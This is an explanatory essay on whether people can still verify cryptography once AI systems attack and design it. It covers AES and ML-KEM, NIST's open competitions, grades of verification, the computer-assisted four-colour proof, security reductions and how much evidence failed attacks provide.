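# Can people still verify cryptography when AI systems design it and attack it?

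## How a cipher comes to be trusted

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping information secret and for showing who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. Banks, messaging services, governments and phone makers all depend on it. The small lock beside a web address, for example, means that the browser and the site are encrypting what they send each other. The methods are mostly public, and anyone can download the full description of the cipher that protects a bank transfer. The key, a long random number that the cipher takes as an input along with the message, stays secret. Publication lets outsiders try to break a method, and cryptographers trust the ones that many capable people have attacked for years without success.

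### The basic kinds of scheme

Cryptographers call a complete method a scheme, and four kinds do most of the everyday work.

In *symmetric encryption*, both sides use the same key to encrypt and decrypt messages. A laptop and a home Wi-Fi router protect their traffic this way, usually with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES splits data into 128-bit blocks and scrambles each one under a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. It repeats a short routine, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on the length of the key. A round treats the block as a small grid of bytes. It replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and combines the result with part of the key (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, 2001).

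*Public-key encryption* lets two parties who have never met establish a shared key. Each party can make a pair of linked keys, publish one and keep the other private. When someone opens a shopping site, the browser makes such a pair and sends the public key to the site. The site uses it to encrypt a fresh random secret, which only the browser's private key can decrypt. Both sides then use that secret to encrypt their messages symmetrically. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange has the public key and the encrypted secret, but should still be unable to work out the secret itself. Such a scheme is called a key-encapsulation mechanism.

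A *digital signature* also uses a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A phone maker signs each software update this way. The phone has carried the maker's public key since it left the factory, and it rejects any update whose signature does not match. A matching signature shows that the update came from the holder of the private key and that nobody changed it on the way.

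A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits, in a way that makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. A publisher can post a program's fingerprint next to the download link, and users can recompute it from their copy to check that the file arrived intact. Signature schemes also use hash functions, because signing a short fingerprint is faster than signing a long file.

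### Bits of security, assumptions and margins

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n basic operations, such as trial encryptions, so every extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Hardware that performs a trillion operations a second would complete 2^64 operations in about 213 days, but 2^128 would take it roughly 10^19 years, or nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. A million such machines would complete 2^64 operations in 18 seconds and would still need about 11 trillion years for 2^128.

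The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard cipher from 1977, had keys of only 56 bits. In 1998 a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack recovered a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another, according to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021), a history by Smid, the official who ran the search for a replacement. With a 128-bit AES key, the same attack takes 2^127 trials on average, half the number of possible keys.

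That definition depends on the best known attack, so a cipher's security figure drops when somebody finds a better one. Triple DES, a stopgap that runs DES three times under three separate keys, has 168 bits of key but only about 112 bits of security, because attackers have a method that takes less work than trying every key.

For public-key schemes, the figure also depends on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. RSA, the first practical public-key scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but today's computers would need many trillions of years, using any known method, to recover the primes from a product of the size used in online banking. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, adds that public-key encryption has fewer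 alternatives to fall back on than symmetric encryption does. Mathematicians know many ways to scramble data that look hard to undo, but only a handful of highly structured problems that let strangers agree on a secret in public.

A *reduction* is a proof that shows how to turn any method of breaking a scheme into a method of solving the hard problem the scheme is based on. If the problem is hard, no attack that fits the proof's definition can exist. If the problem turns out to be easy, the proof is still correct, but it no longer gives any assurance that the scheme is secure.

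Nobody has proved that breaking AES is as hard as a famous problem like factoring, so cryptographers judge it by how far their attacks get. They attack versions of the cipher with fewer rounds, and call the gap between the most rounds they can break and the full number the *security margin*. When Nechvatal and colleagues compared the five AES finalists, attackers had broken 6 or 7 of the 10 rounds that the eventual winner uses with 128-bit keys, though the 7-round attack needed almost every possible pair of plaintext and ciphertext blocks. Against Serpent, another finalist, they had broken at most 9 of 32 rounds. The comparison is rough, and Nechvatal and colleagues conceded that estimating the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork". A simple cipher that draws more scrutiny will look weaker than an awkward one that few people have had time to study, and an attack on 7 rounds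 may never extend to 10.

### The layers that have to be right

A sound cipher can still fail to protect a message, because it sits in a stack of things that all have to hold. The clearest example is ML-KEM, the key-encapsulation mechanism that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a standard in 2024. Its hard problem goes by the name of *module learning with errors*. In the plain version of the problem, someone takes a public table of numbers **A** and a secret list **s**, multiplies them, adds a list of small random errors **e**, and publishes the result:

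**b** = **A** **s** + **e** (mod *q*)

where "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number *q*. Without the errors, anyone could recover **s** with school algebra. With them, nobody knows an efficient method, on an ordinary computer or a quantum one. Mathematicians can restate the task as a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and so they call ML-KEM a lattice scheme. ML-KEM uses a more structured version, in which each entry of the table is a polynomial with 256 coefficients and *q* is 3,329. The structure keeps the keys small and the arithmetic fast, and it also gives attackers a pattern to look for.

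| Layer | In ML-KEM | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problem | Module learning with errors | Someone finds a fast way to solve it |
| Scheme | The recipe for making keys and for wrapping and unwrapping a secret | An attacker gets around the problem without solving it |
| Parameters | Three sizes: ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 | The chosen size is too small for the best attack |
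| Proof | The reduction from scheme to problem | The argument has a gap, or its definition of an attack leaves out a real one |
| Code | The library inside a browser or server | A programming error exposes the key |
| Chip | The processor or smart card that runs the code | Its timing or power use gives the key away |

DES failed at the third layer. Researchers had found shortcuts through its design, but these needed at least 2^43 known blocks of text encrypted under a single key, and Deep Crack instead exploited the short key. The software that implements AES or ML-KEM can fail even when the mathematics is sound. A reviewer who checks one layer therefore learns little about the next, and each requires different skills. Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTREC*, evaluated ML-KEM for the Japanese government's cipher-assessment programme and examined the reasons for the design,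 the proofs, the concrete resources attacks require and the leakage from real devices separately.

The table's first row still rests only on a belief. NIST writes in the standard that ML-KEM "is believed to be secure", as quoted in CyberArk's *NIST Publishes 3 Post-Quantum Cryptographic Standards*.

### How an open competition works

NIST adopted open competitions after a failure. In 1993 the US government proposed a classified cipher, Skipjack, inside a tamper-resistant chip that would let officials with a court order recover encrypted messages. Five invited experts examined the cipher and vouched for it, but by Smid's account they changed few minds. A year later Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the mechanism meant to give officials access. NIST concluded that outsiders would have to help design, test and choose the successor to DES.

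NIST announced the plan in January 1997 and held a public workshop that April, where participants argued over key length. NIST had faced suspicion over the key length of DES for two decades. In September it issued the formal call for ciphers, asking for a full written specification, working source code and the designers' own analysis of known attacks. The winning cipher had to be free for anyone in the world to use.

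NIST received 21 submissions, six of them incomplete. It published the other 15 ciphers, which came from teams in twelve countries, and invited everyone to break them. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, called the contest a "cryptographic demolition derby" because the entrants had good reason to attack one another's designs. NIST had no money to pay for the analysis and doubted that its own staff could examine every candidate. The winner would gain honour, and everyone else would have good subjects for papers. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers in the audience proposed attacks while the designers were still answering questions.

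By the second conference, in Rome the following March, researchers had claimed attacks on five candidates. NIST asked attendees which ciphers should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. FROG and LOKI97, two of the ciphers under attack, each got one vote in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the vote as informal advice and named five finalists that August. In the second round, NIST received 136 sets of public comments, and no one reported an attack on any finalist at its full number of rounds.

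NIST's team chose the winner by judgement, having deliberately declined to reduce the decision to a score. At the last conference, the organisers asked each finalist's team which rival it would choose. Four of the five named Rijndael, on condition that it ran for at least 18 rounds. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 without changing the number of rounds. It had rated Rijndael's security margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high", but Rijndael ran well on everything from servers to smart cards. NIST published the AES standard in November 2001, after another period of public comment on the draft. Laboratories then began to test products against it, and by 2020 more than 5,700 implementations had passed, according to NIST's *AES Development*. These tests of the code layer show that a product computes AES correctly, but they don't measure the strength of AES itself.

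NIST repeated the exercise for public-key schemes because of quantum computers, machines that would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. It would also break the elliptic-curve schemes that have largely replaced RSA on the web, but would weaken symmetric ciphers and hash functions much less. Nobody has yet built a large enough machine, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if one is built. *Post-quantum* schemes run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

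*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes this second contest. NIST issued the call in December 2016 and received 82 submissions, of which it accepted 69. It cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020, and named four winners in July 2022. Submitters had to meet precise definitions of security, and NIST encouraged proofs but did not require them. NIST again relied heavily on public attacks to narrow the field. Some of these attacks came very late, including one that broke SIKE after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round. NIST published drafts of three standards in August 2023, took comments, and announced the final versions in *Announcing Approval of Three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024). ML-KEM, originally submitted as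 Kyber, establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA, originally submitted as Dilithium, makes digital signatures. Both are lattice schemes. The third, SLH-DSA, makes signatures using only hash functions, so NIST can fall back on it if lattice schemes prove insecure.

The new schemes send more data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes of traffic with ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme. Even so, more than 35% of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, the network company that published the guide, already used post-quantum encryption that year. NIST kept looking for more signature schemes, and in 2026 it moved nine candidates into a third round after 18 months of evaluation.

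All of this depends on a small number of people. Researchers posted roughly 2,300 papers to the field's main archive in 2025, from which AI Frontiers infers that a few thousand cryptographers are active worldwide, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work.

In 2026 AI systems joined them. In July the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found programming errors in major cryptographic libraries, and then better attacks on HAWK, one of the nine signature candidates, and on a 7-round version of AES. The model also wrote the code that tested its attack on HAWK. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that Google researchers used AI to prove mathematically that the messaging app Signal's protocol is secure. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak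 spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with machine-checked proofs, on 30 November. They include a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics beneath ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but at the sizes in real use this attack is far slower than those already known.

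## What it means for people to be able to verify cryptography

Claude Mythos Preview wrote code to test its attack on HAWK, and Anthropic's lattice papers came with machine-checked proofs. A cryptographer can run that code or rerun the proof checker without following how the model arrived at either result. Whether this counts as verification depends on how the term is defined.

A claim about cryptography is *human-verifiable* if people can determine whether it is true without trusting the machine that made it. The definition applies to single claims, such as "this attack recovers keys" or "this library computes ML-KEM correctly", because people may be able to check one and not the other.

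### Four grades of checking

*Following* is the most demanding grade. It requires a person to go through every step of an argument and see that each is right, as a specialist might with the proof that ML-KEM is secure if its underlying lattice problem is hard.

In *testing*, a person runs a test whose outcome settles the claim, wherever the claim came from. Suppose a machine reports that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. Finding those two factors by hand could take years, but anyone with pencil and paper can multiply them to check. Some tests leave a small chance of error. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe Michael Rabin's method for deciding whether a very large number is prime, which takes a reasonable amount of time if the user accepts a vanishingly small probability of a wrong answer.

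A person can also *trust an inspected checker*, a small program that checks more steps than anyone could read. Proof assistants such as Lean contain one. The person reads the checker's code and the exact statement it accepted, but not the steps in between. The compiler and the hardware also have to work correctly. Everything that a check depends on in this way is its *trusted base*.

The last grade is *testimony*, where a person relies on what experts or institutions report.

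The grades are ordered by how much a person must take on trust, from least to most, but a grade that requires less trust isn't always more reliable. A tired reader of a long proof can miss an error that a test would expose in a second. The grades also overlap. The RSA numbers used in online banking have more than 600 digits, and hardly anyone would multiply their factors without a computer, so even that test requires a little trust in a program.

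It also matters who does the checking.

| | Any citizen | A specialist | A community over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Sees why each extra key bit doubles the work of trying every key | Reads ML-KEM's security proof line by line | Rewrites a proof in several forms and finds gaps that single readers missed |
| Testing | Multiplies two claimed factors, or recomputes a download's fingerprint | Runs a claimed attack against a key made for the purpose | Repeats the attack with separately written code |
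| Inspected checker | Can run the checker but can seldom read it | Reads the checker's code and the statement it accepted | Writes rival checkers and compares their answers |
| Testimony | Trusts the lock beside a web address | Uses a result from a neighbouring field | Keeps using a standard after its first reviewers have retired |

### Understanding and auditing

A person can check a scheme and still not know why it is secure. *Understanding* a scheme means knowing which ideas make attacks fail, well enough to predict what would happen if a designer changed a parameter or left out a step. *Auditing* it means determining whether it meets a stated requirement. Laboratories that test AES products are auditing, which they can do without knowing why AES resists attack. A cryptographer may understand why the random errors in ML-KEM prevent attackers from finding the key with school algebra, yet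 never have looked at the library her browser uses.

Mathematicians have long cared about the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. De Millo and colleagues quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, as saying that readers who verify every deduction in a proof without seeing what led to that chain of deductions have not understood it. An audit may be enough for users of cryptography, since a payment is equally safe whether or not anyone understands the proof. Designers need to understand the proof because they have to decide what to change when an attack appears.

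### A proof that nobody could read

In 1976, Appel and Haken used computers to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. By their account, the proof's length and use of computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to it.

The proof assumes that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. But no map containing one of these arrangements can be the smallest that needs five colours, so no such map exists. Alfred Kempe tried this in 1879 with a list of four cases, and Percy Heawood found the error that invalidated his proof eleven years later. Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that the successful proof has more than a thousand cases. Working through them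 without a computer is practically impossible.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof" of the four-color theorem. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, people find a traditional proof convincing, can survey it, and can put it into formal logic. Nobody could survey this proof in a lifetime, so confidence in it depended on trusting a machine. That trust rests on experience, like trust in a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians had introduced an experiment into mathematics, along with the kind of error that experiments bring.

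Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An argument doesn't become a different kind of thing because a student can't follow it, or even because no mathematician can. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer calculation is partly empirical, but said the same of any long calculation by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko about how people know the theorem, but thought a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Cook (1998), in *4CT vs FLT*, drew a comparison with mathematics done without computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures, runs to thousands of journal pages, and probably no single mathematician has read and checked them all.

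Appel defended the work as an "easily replicable proof" because a doubtful reader could write a fresh program, enter the same inputs and run the check again. He also recalled that at an early talk, people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

Tymoczko was right that nobody had followed the whole proof, but that doesn't mean nobody had checked it. Secco and Pereira point out that he used the word "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes going through it step by step. They borrow the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between verifying each step and grasping why the steps are sufficient. Mathematicians could see why clearing the whole list would prove the theorem, even though a machine had to clear it. Outsiders could also look for mistakes, and in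 the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, found one that Appel and Haken judged not to affect the result. By 2008 Georges Gonthier had put the entire argument into a proof assistant, which raised it to the grade of the inspected checker.

Many mathematicians still wanted something else. In a passage that jasonhong quotes on an online forum, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding" and hardly at all to doubt about the theorem. More than twenty years after the proof, which had by then passed repeated audits, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

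### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues extended the dispute to software by attacking program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They argued that such proofs would never earn anyone's confidence, because confidence in a proof comes from other people. A mathematician with a new proof first tells friends about it. If they find it believable, the mathematician writes it up and referees read it. Other mathematicians then restate the theorem in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and each use that causes no contradiction adds to their belief in it.

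One of their stories shows that this process can be powerful but slow. An American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and each tried hard to find the other's mistake, but neither could. The Japanese team reconsidered only after a third group separately proved the American result.

De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this for a program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so anyone who believes it does so "as a pure act of faith".

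The journal printed replies that November in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that he did not want its correctness "decided by a general election". He considered a program without any demonstration that it works to be only a conjecture. W. D. Maurer observed that programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped that programmers would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also separated the question of whether a program meets its specification from the question of whether the specification is what its users wanted. Mathematics can settle only the first. A verified payroll program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not rule that out.

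Other letters criticized the verifiers. Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier, and what people should conclude if it approved itself. Joshua Turner pointed out that somebody has to write the specification in machine-readable form. The specification is then in effect another program, as open to mistakes as the one being verified.

In their answer, De Millo and colleagues agreed that social processes work well for algorithms, which are short and interesting, but not for the code of an accounting package, which is valuable but very dull. Similarly, in cryptography, a cipher such as AES is compact enough to attract ambitious readers, while library code attracts far fewer. This may help explain why Claude Mythos Preview could still find programming errors in major libraries.

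De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real program, but developers now ship verified cryptographic code. They also argued that someone has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, which is still true. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credited their paper with "some excellent observations" but rejected its conclusions about program verification. Lipton reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that the paper was about to appear in a collection of classics, over the objections of one of the editor's colleagues.

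### A check for every citizen

So far the checkers have been specialists, but in 2009 a German court had to decide what everyone else was entitled to check. About two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and counted them internally. A federal institute had examined samples and the interior ministry had approved the machines, but the ministry refused to release the test reports, citing company secrets.

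In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that this use of the machines was unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expert knowledge. A display showing that the machine had registered a ballot was inadequate, because voters still had to trust the machine. Official testing could not make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves. Publishing the source code would not help much either, since only interested specialists could evaluate it. The judges were also concerned that a single faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery. EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009) reports that the election result stood because nobody had produced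 evidence of errors.

The court still allowed the use of computers. A machine could print a paper record for each voter to check before casting the final ballot, and officials could collect the slips for a recount. Citizens could then test the result without understanding the software, by counting the slips and comparing the total with the machine's.

The judgment concerned elections, and the judges based it on democracy, the republic and the rule of law. Nobody has a similar constitutional right to check the cipher in a banking app. But the judgment shows that a society can decide which grade of verification it owes to whom, and that it can require a simple check on a complicated machine's output without requiring anyone to understand how the machine works.

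### What users of AES ever had

By the German standard, the public has never been able to verify AES. Ordinary users rely on NIST, browser makers and banks to vouch for the cipher, and most don't know it exists. They could download and read the specification, but they would not learn from it whether an attack exists.

Specialists have been able to check more for themselves. They can follow each step of the cipher, read the published attacks on reduced versions and run those that need less computation. But they have no proof that the cipher is secure, and each specialist knows about most of the failed attacks from other people's papers, so for those attacks they rely on testimony too.

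Such testimony varies widely in quality. The experts who vouched for Skipjack had examined a classified design. The reports about AES came from rivals working in public, and anyone who doubted a result could try to reproduce it. Users who couldn't check the cipher themselves relied on people who could and who had reason to report any flaw they found. Since these users made no checks of their own, if machines change this arrangement, it will be by weakening the specialists' checks.

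### The main argument

The case for expecting human verification to end has three premises:

1. Machines will produce most attacks, designs, proofs and code in cryptography.
2. People will be unable to follow that work, either in depth or at the pace at which it arrives.
3. Nothing short of following it counts as a check.

If all three are true, people will lose the ability to verify cryptography, apart from whatever part of it they still produce themselves.

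The first premise is a forecast, and people can gather evidence about it by recording who finds the attacks that force designers to withdraw a scheme, who writes the schemes that enter competitions, and who writes the code in the main libraries. The results of 2026 support the forecast for attacks and bug-finding, but so far offer little evidence about design. The forecast would look weaker if AI systems kept extending known attacks for years without producing a scheme that anyone wanted to adopt.

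People might fail to understand machine results in depth or fail to keep pace with them, and each possibility needs separate evidence. To measure depth, one could give specialists a machine's result, without access to the machine, and see whether they can explain why it works, spot a planted error and adapt the idea to a related scheme. To measure pace, one could compare the number of new results with the hours reviewers have. A growing backlog would suggest that people are falling behind, as would a run of accepted results that later turned out to be wrong. Reviewers might also lose skill as machines take over the practice they learned from. But specialists may still be able to restate machine-found attacks in a few familiar steps, or AI systems may get better at explaining them.

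Even if people can't follow most of the work, a standards body can still decline a design that its reviewers don't understand. That option doesn't exist for attacks, because a working attack breaks a scheme whether or not anyone understands it.

The third premise is about what should count as a check, so the evidence for it comes from how well the other grades perform. It gains support when a flawed program passes its tests, or when a checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. Claims that no test can settle also support it. For example, running an attack can show that a scheme is weak but can't show that every attack will fail. The four-colour theorem and the paper ballot count against the premise. Kempe's proof does too, because it misled people for eleven years even though they could follow it.

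For people to be able to verify cryptography, it is plausibly enough that some of them can follow the work and give everyone else a basis for trust. A stricter, less plausible reading requires everyone who relies on a result to follow it, but users of AES never did, so AI would not change their position. AI systems could remove everyone else's basis for trust, though, by producing schemes that even specialists can't follow. The dispute is then over whether tests, and checkers that people have inspected, can give specialists good enough grounds to vouch for those schemes.

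## Why security can be disproved but rarely proved

A cryptographer who says that a scheme is weak can demonstrate it to anyone. A doubter generates several new key pairs and hands over only the public keys. If the cryptographer can recover the private keys, the scheme is broken. No similar test exists for the claim that a scheme is secure, because that claim covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Even many failed attacks don't show that the next one will fail.

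Mathematicians can sometimes prove things about all possible algorithms. But for almost any practical scheme, a proof that no algorithm can break it quickly would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Finding a private key is such a problem, since a computer can check a proposed key by decrypting a test message with it. If P equals NP, every public-key scheme has a fast method of finding private keys, so a proof that even one scheme has no fast attack would show that P and NP differ. The same reasoning applies to symmetric ciphers, apart from a few such as the one-time pad, whose key is as long as the message.

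An answer to P versus NP would still leave the security of real schemes open. If P and NP differ, some instances of some problems are hard, but users generate their keys at random, and random instances might still be easy. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that if P equals NP, the consequences depend on how fast the new methods are. In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, *n*. A method that takes *n*^100 steps qualifies, but on a 128-bit key it would need 2^700 steps, while there are only 2^128 keys to try.

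An attack is easy to check only when someone can run it. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. No existing machine could run it, so experts had to read the proof, and TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that they took eight days to find the error. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work had inspired Shor's factoring algorithm, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattice problems. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that a critic identified a false step within days. Three other researchers then proved that the procedure discards too much information to find the hidden answer. Simon has not withdrawn his claim. Even if everyone accepts the refutation, it rules out only this algorithm, and another might still solve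 the problem quickly.

### What a reduction gives

Without an unconditional proof of security, cryptographers use a reduction. They assume that one problem is hard and prove that an attack on the scheme could be turned into a solution to that problem. The more efficient this conversion is, the more the proof guarantees.

Suppose the best method of solving some problem costs 2^128 operations, and a signature scheme comes with a reduction to it. The reduction describes a solver, a program that uses any successful forger to solve the problem. The solver hides the problem inside one of the 2^40 messages that the forger might choose, and it gets the answer only if the forger picks that message. On average it has to run the forger about 2^40 times. If one forgery costs *T* operations, the solver costs about 2^40 × *T*. That total can't be less than 2^128, so

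*T* ≥ 2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88.

The proof guarantees 88 bits of security, 40 fewer than the problem has. Cryptographers call such a reduction *loose*. A million machines, each performing a trillion operations a second, could complete 2^88 operations in about ten years. The scheme may well have all 128 bits, but the proof doesn't show it. A loose reduction doesn't mean that anyone knows an attack that takes 2^88 operations. A designer who wants the proof to guarantee 128 bits must start from a problem with 168, which means larger keys and slower signatures.

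Lattice schemes have an unusually strong kind of reduction. In 2005 Oded Regev showed that anyone who could solve random instances of learning with errors could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. This addresses the worry that random keys might be easy to break. The argument still depends on those hardest instances being hard to solve, and it doesn't by itself establish how secure any particular key size is.

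A reduction also shows only that an attack on the scheme would solve the underlying problem, not that solving the problem would break the scheme. Fernandez points out that, for lattice signatures, an algorithm that solved the problem in the proof would remove the reason for confidence without necessarily letting anyone forge a signature. He also asked what would follow from a fast algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The known reductions would extend it to lattice problems in general, but they don't establish an attack on ML-KEM at the sizes people use.

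A construction can also be flawed when its underlying assumption is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published constructions, and a researcher judged what they found. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims, each "one level above its supporting assumption". One was a commitment scheme, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, which its sender could open to reveal any message. Another was a voting protocol that had lost the property meant to stop voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. In some cases the proof or the choice of parameters relied on a different probability distribution from the one the designers claimed.

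### Five possible worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are all consistent with what mathematicians can prove. They differ in which problems are hard, and so in which kinds of cryptography can exist.

| World | Which problems are hard | What cryptography can exist |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so: whatever is quick to check is quick to solve | Almost none |
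| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but nobody can readily produce them | Almost none |
| Pessiland | People can produce hard instances, but not along with their solutions | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Symmetric encryption, hash functions and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | All of these and public-key encryption |

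AI Frontiers reports that specialists broadly agree the real world is one of the last two. A symmetric cipher only has to scramble data thoroughly, and if someone found a trick against one design, cryptographers could try another or add rounds. The security writer Bruce Schneier once described hypothetical aliens with enough mathematical theory to break every cipher. He thought public-key schemes might be vulnerable to such theory, but he couldn't imagine a future in which symmetric ciphers were, because they are "so much nonlinear muddle".

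Public-key encryption needs a function that is easy to reverse with the private key and hard to reverse without it, so scrambling alone is not enough. Most of the known functions of this kind are based on factoring, elliptic curves, lattices or error-correcting codes, and each of these has a regular structure that attackers can also study.

### Could AI show that public-key encryption is impossible?

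In September 2026 AI Frontiers argued that AI might reveal the real world to be Minicrypt, a world where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not. Quantum computers would break cryptography based on factoring and elliptic curves, and attackers have already broken many of the proposed replacements. These failures may have a common cause, which is that any problem with enough structure to let strangers agree on a secret also has enough to let an eavesdropper work it out. But the record is also consistent with most new designs being immature, and factoring has remained hard for ordinary computers since RSA appeared in 1977.

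The next premise is that AI will be good at finding attacks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can check whether an attack on a small enough key recovers it. They can also weaken a scheme by varying amounts, so that each new model gets a slightly harder task. AI Frontiers adds that machines will pursue tedious leads that the few hundred specialists in each branch have no time for. This part of the argument is strong, and Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK is some evidence for it.

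Breaking ten public-key schemes does not show that an eleventh will fail, so it is hard to prove that public-key encryption is impossible for the same reason that it is hard to prove a scheme secure. A general method that broke every possible public-key scheme would prove impossibility, but attacks on individual schemes don't provide one. It is harder still to establish that we live in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, because that also requires proving that one-way functions exist, which would show that P and NP differ. AI Frontiers concedes that breaking a particular algorithm is much easier than showing that every relevant one is breakable.

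It also describes how the same outcome could come about without such a proof. NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to reach the systems that need it. If AI systems broke individual schemes often enough, people would always be relying on a broken one. They would have to exchange keys in person or through an intermediary able to read their messages. This is more plausible than a proof of impossibility, but it assumes that there will always be new attacks to find and that replacing schemes will stay slow.

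Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful, though he starts from much the same facts. He thinks too few people have studied the structures beneath public-key encryption to be certain that no good attacks remain. But he considers this the best possible time for a powerful new way of finding attacks, because governments and companies are already replacing their public-key schemes in response to quantum computers, and NIST is still choosing among candidates. Unless machines undermine all the hard problems together, he expects cryptographers to have more confidence in those that survive. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT went further in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), saying that attacks by the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more.

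### How much a failed attack is worth

Green and Vaikuntanathan both assume, as cryptographers long have, that surviving an attack is evidence of security. Edward Parker and Michael Vermeer used the same idea in 2022 when they proposed a public contest to attack the remaining post-quantum candidates, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Hack Post-Quantum Cryptography Now So That Bad Actors Don’t Do It Later*. A researcher had claimed to have broken a leading candidate with a laptop.

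How strong such evidence is depends on how likely the attackers were to succeed. Imagine 100 schemes that look equally sound, of which 20 have an attack. A search that finds such attacks half the time will break 10 of the 20. That leaves 90 unbroken schemes, 10 of which have an attack that the search missed, so a scheme that survives has an 11% chance of being weak. A search that finds attacks 90% of the time will break 18, and only 2 of the remaining 82 will be weak, or 2.4%. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, the chance afterwards is

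*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *d* at 10%, the chance falls only from 20% to about 18%, and the failed search has told people almost nothing.

A second search helps only if it can find attacks the first one missed. If it is independent of the first and also has a 50% chance of finding an attack that exists, the 11% falls to about 6%. If it only repeats the same ideas, the figure stays at 11%, however much computing time it uses. This can happen when one model is run a thousand times, because every run may miss the same attack.

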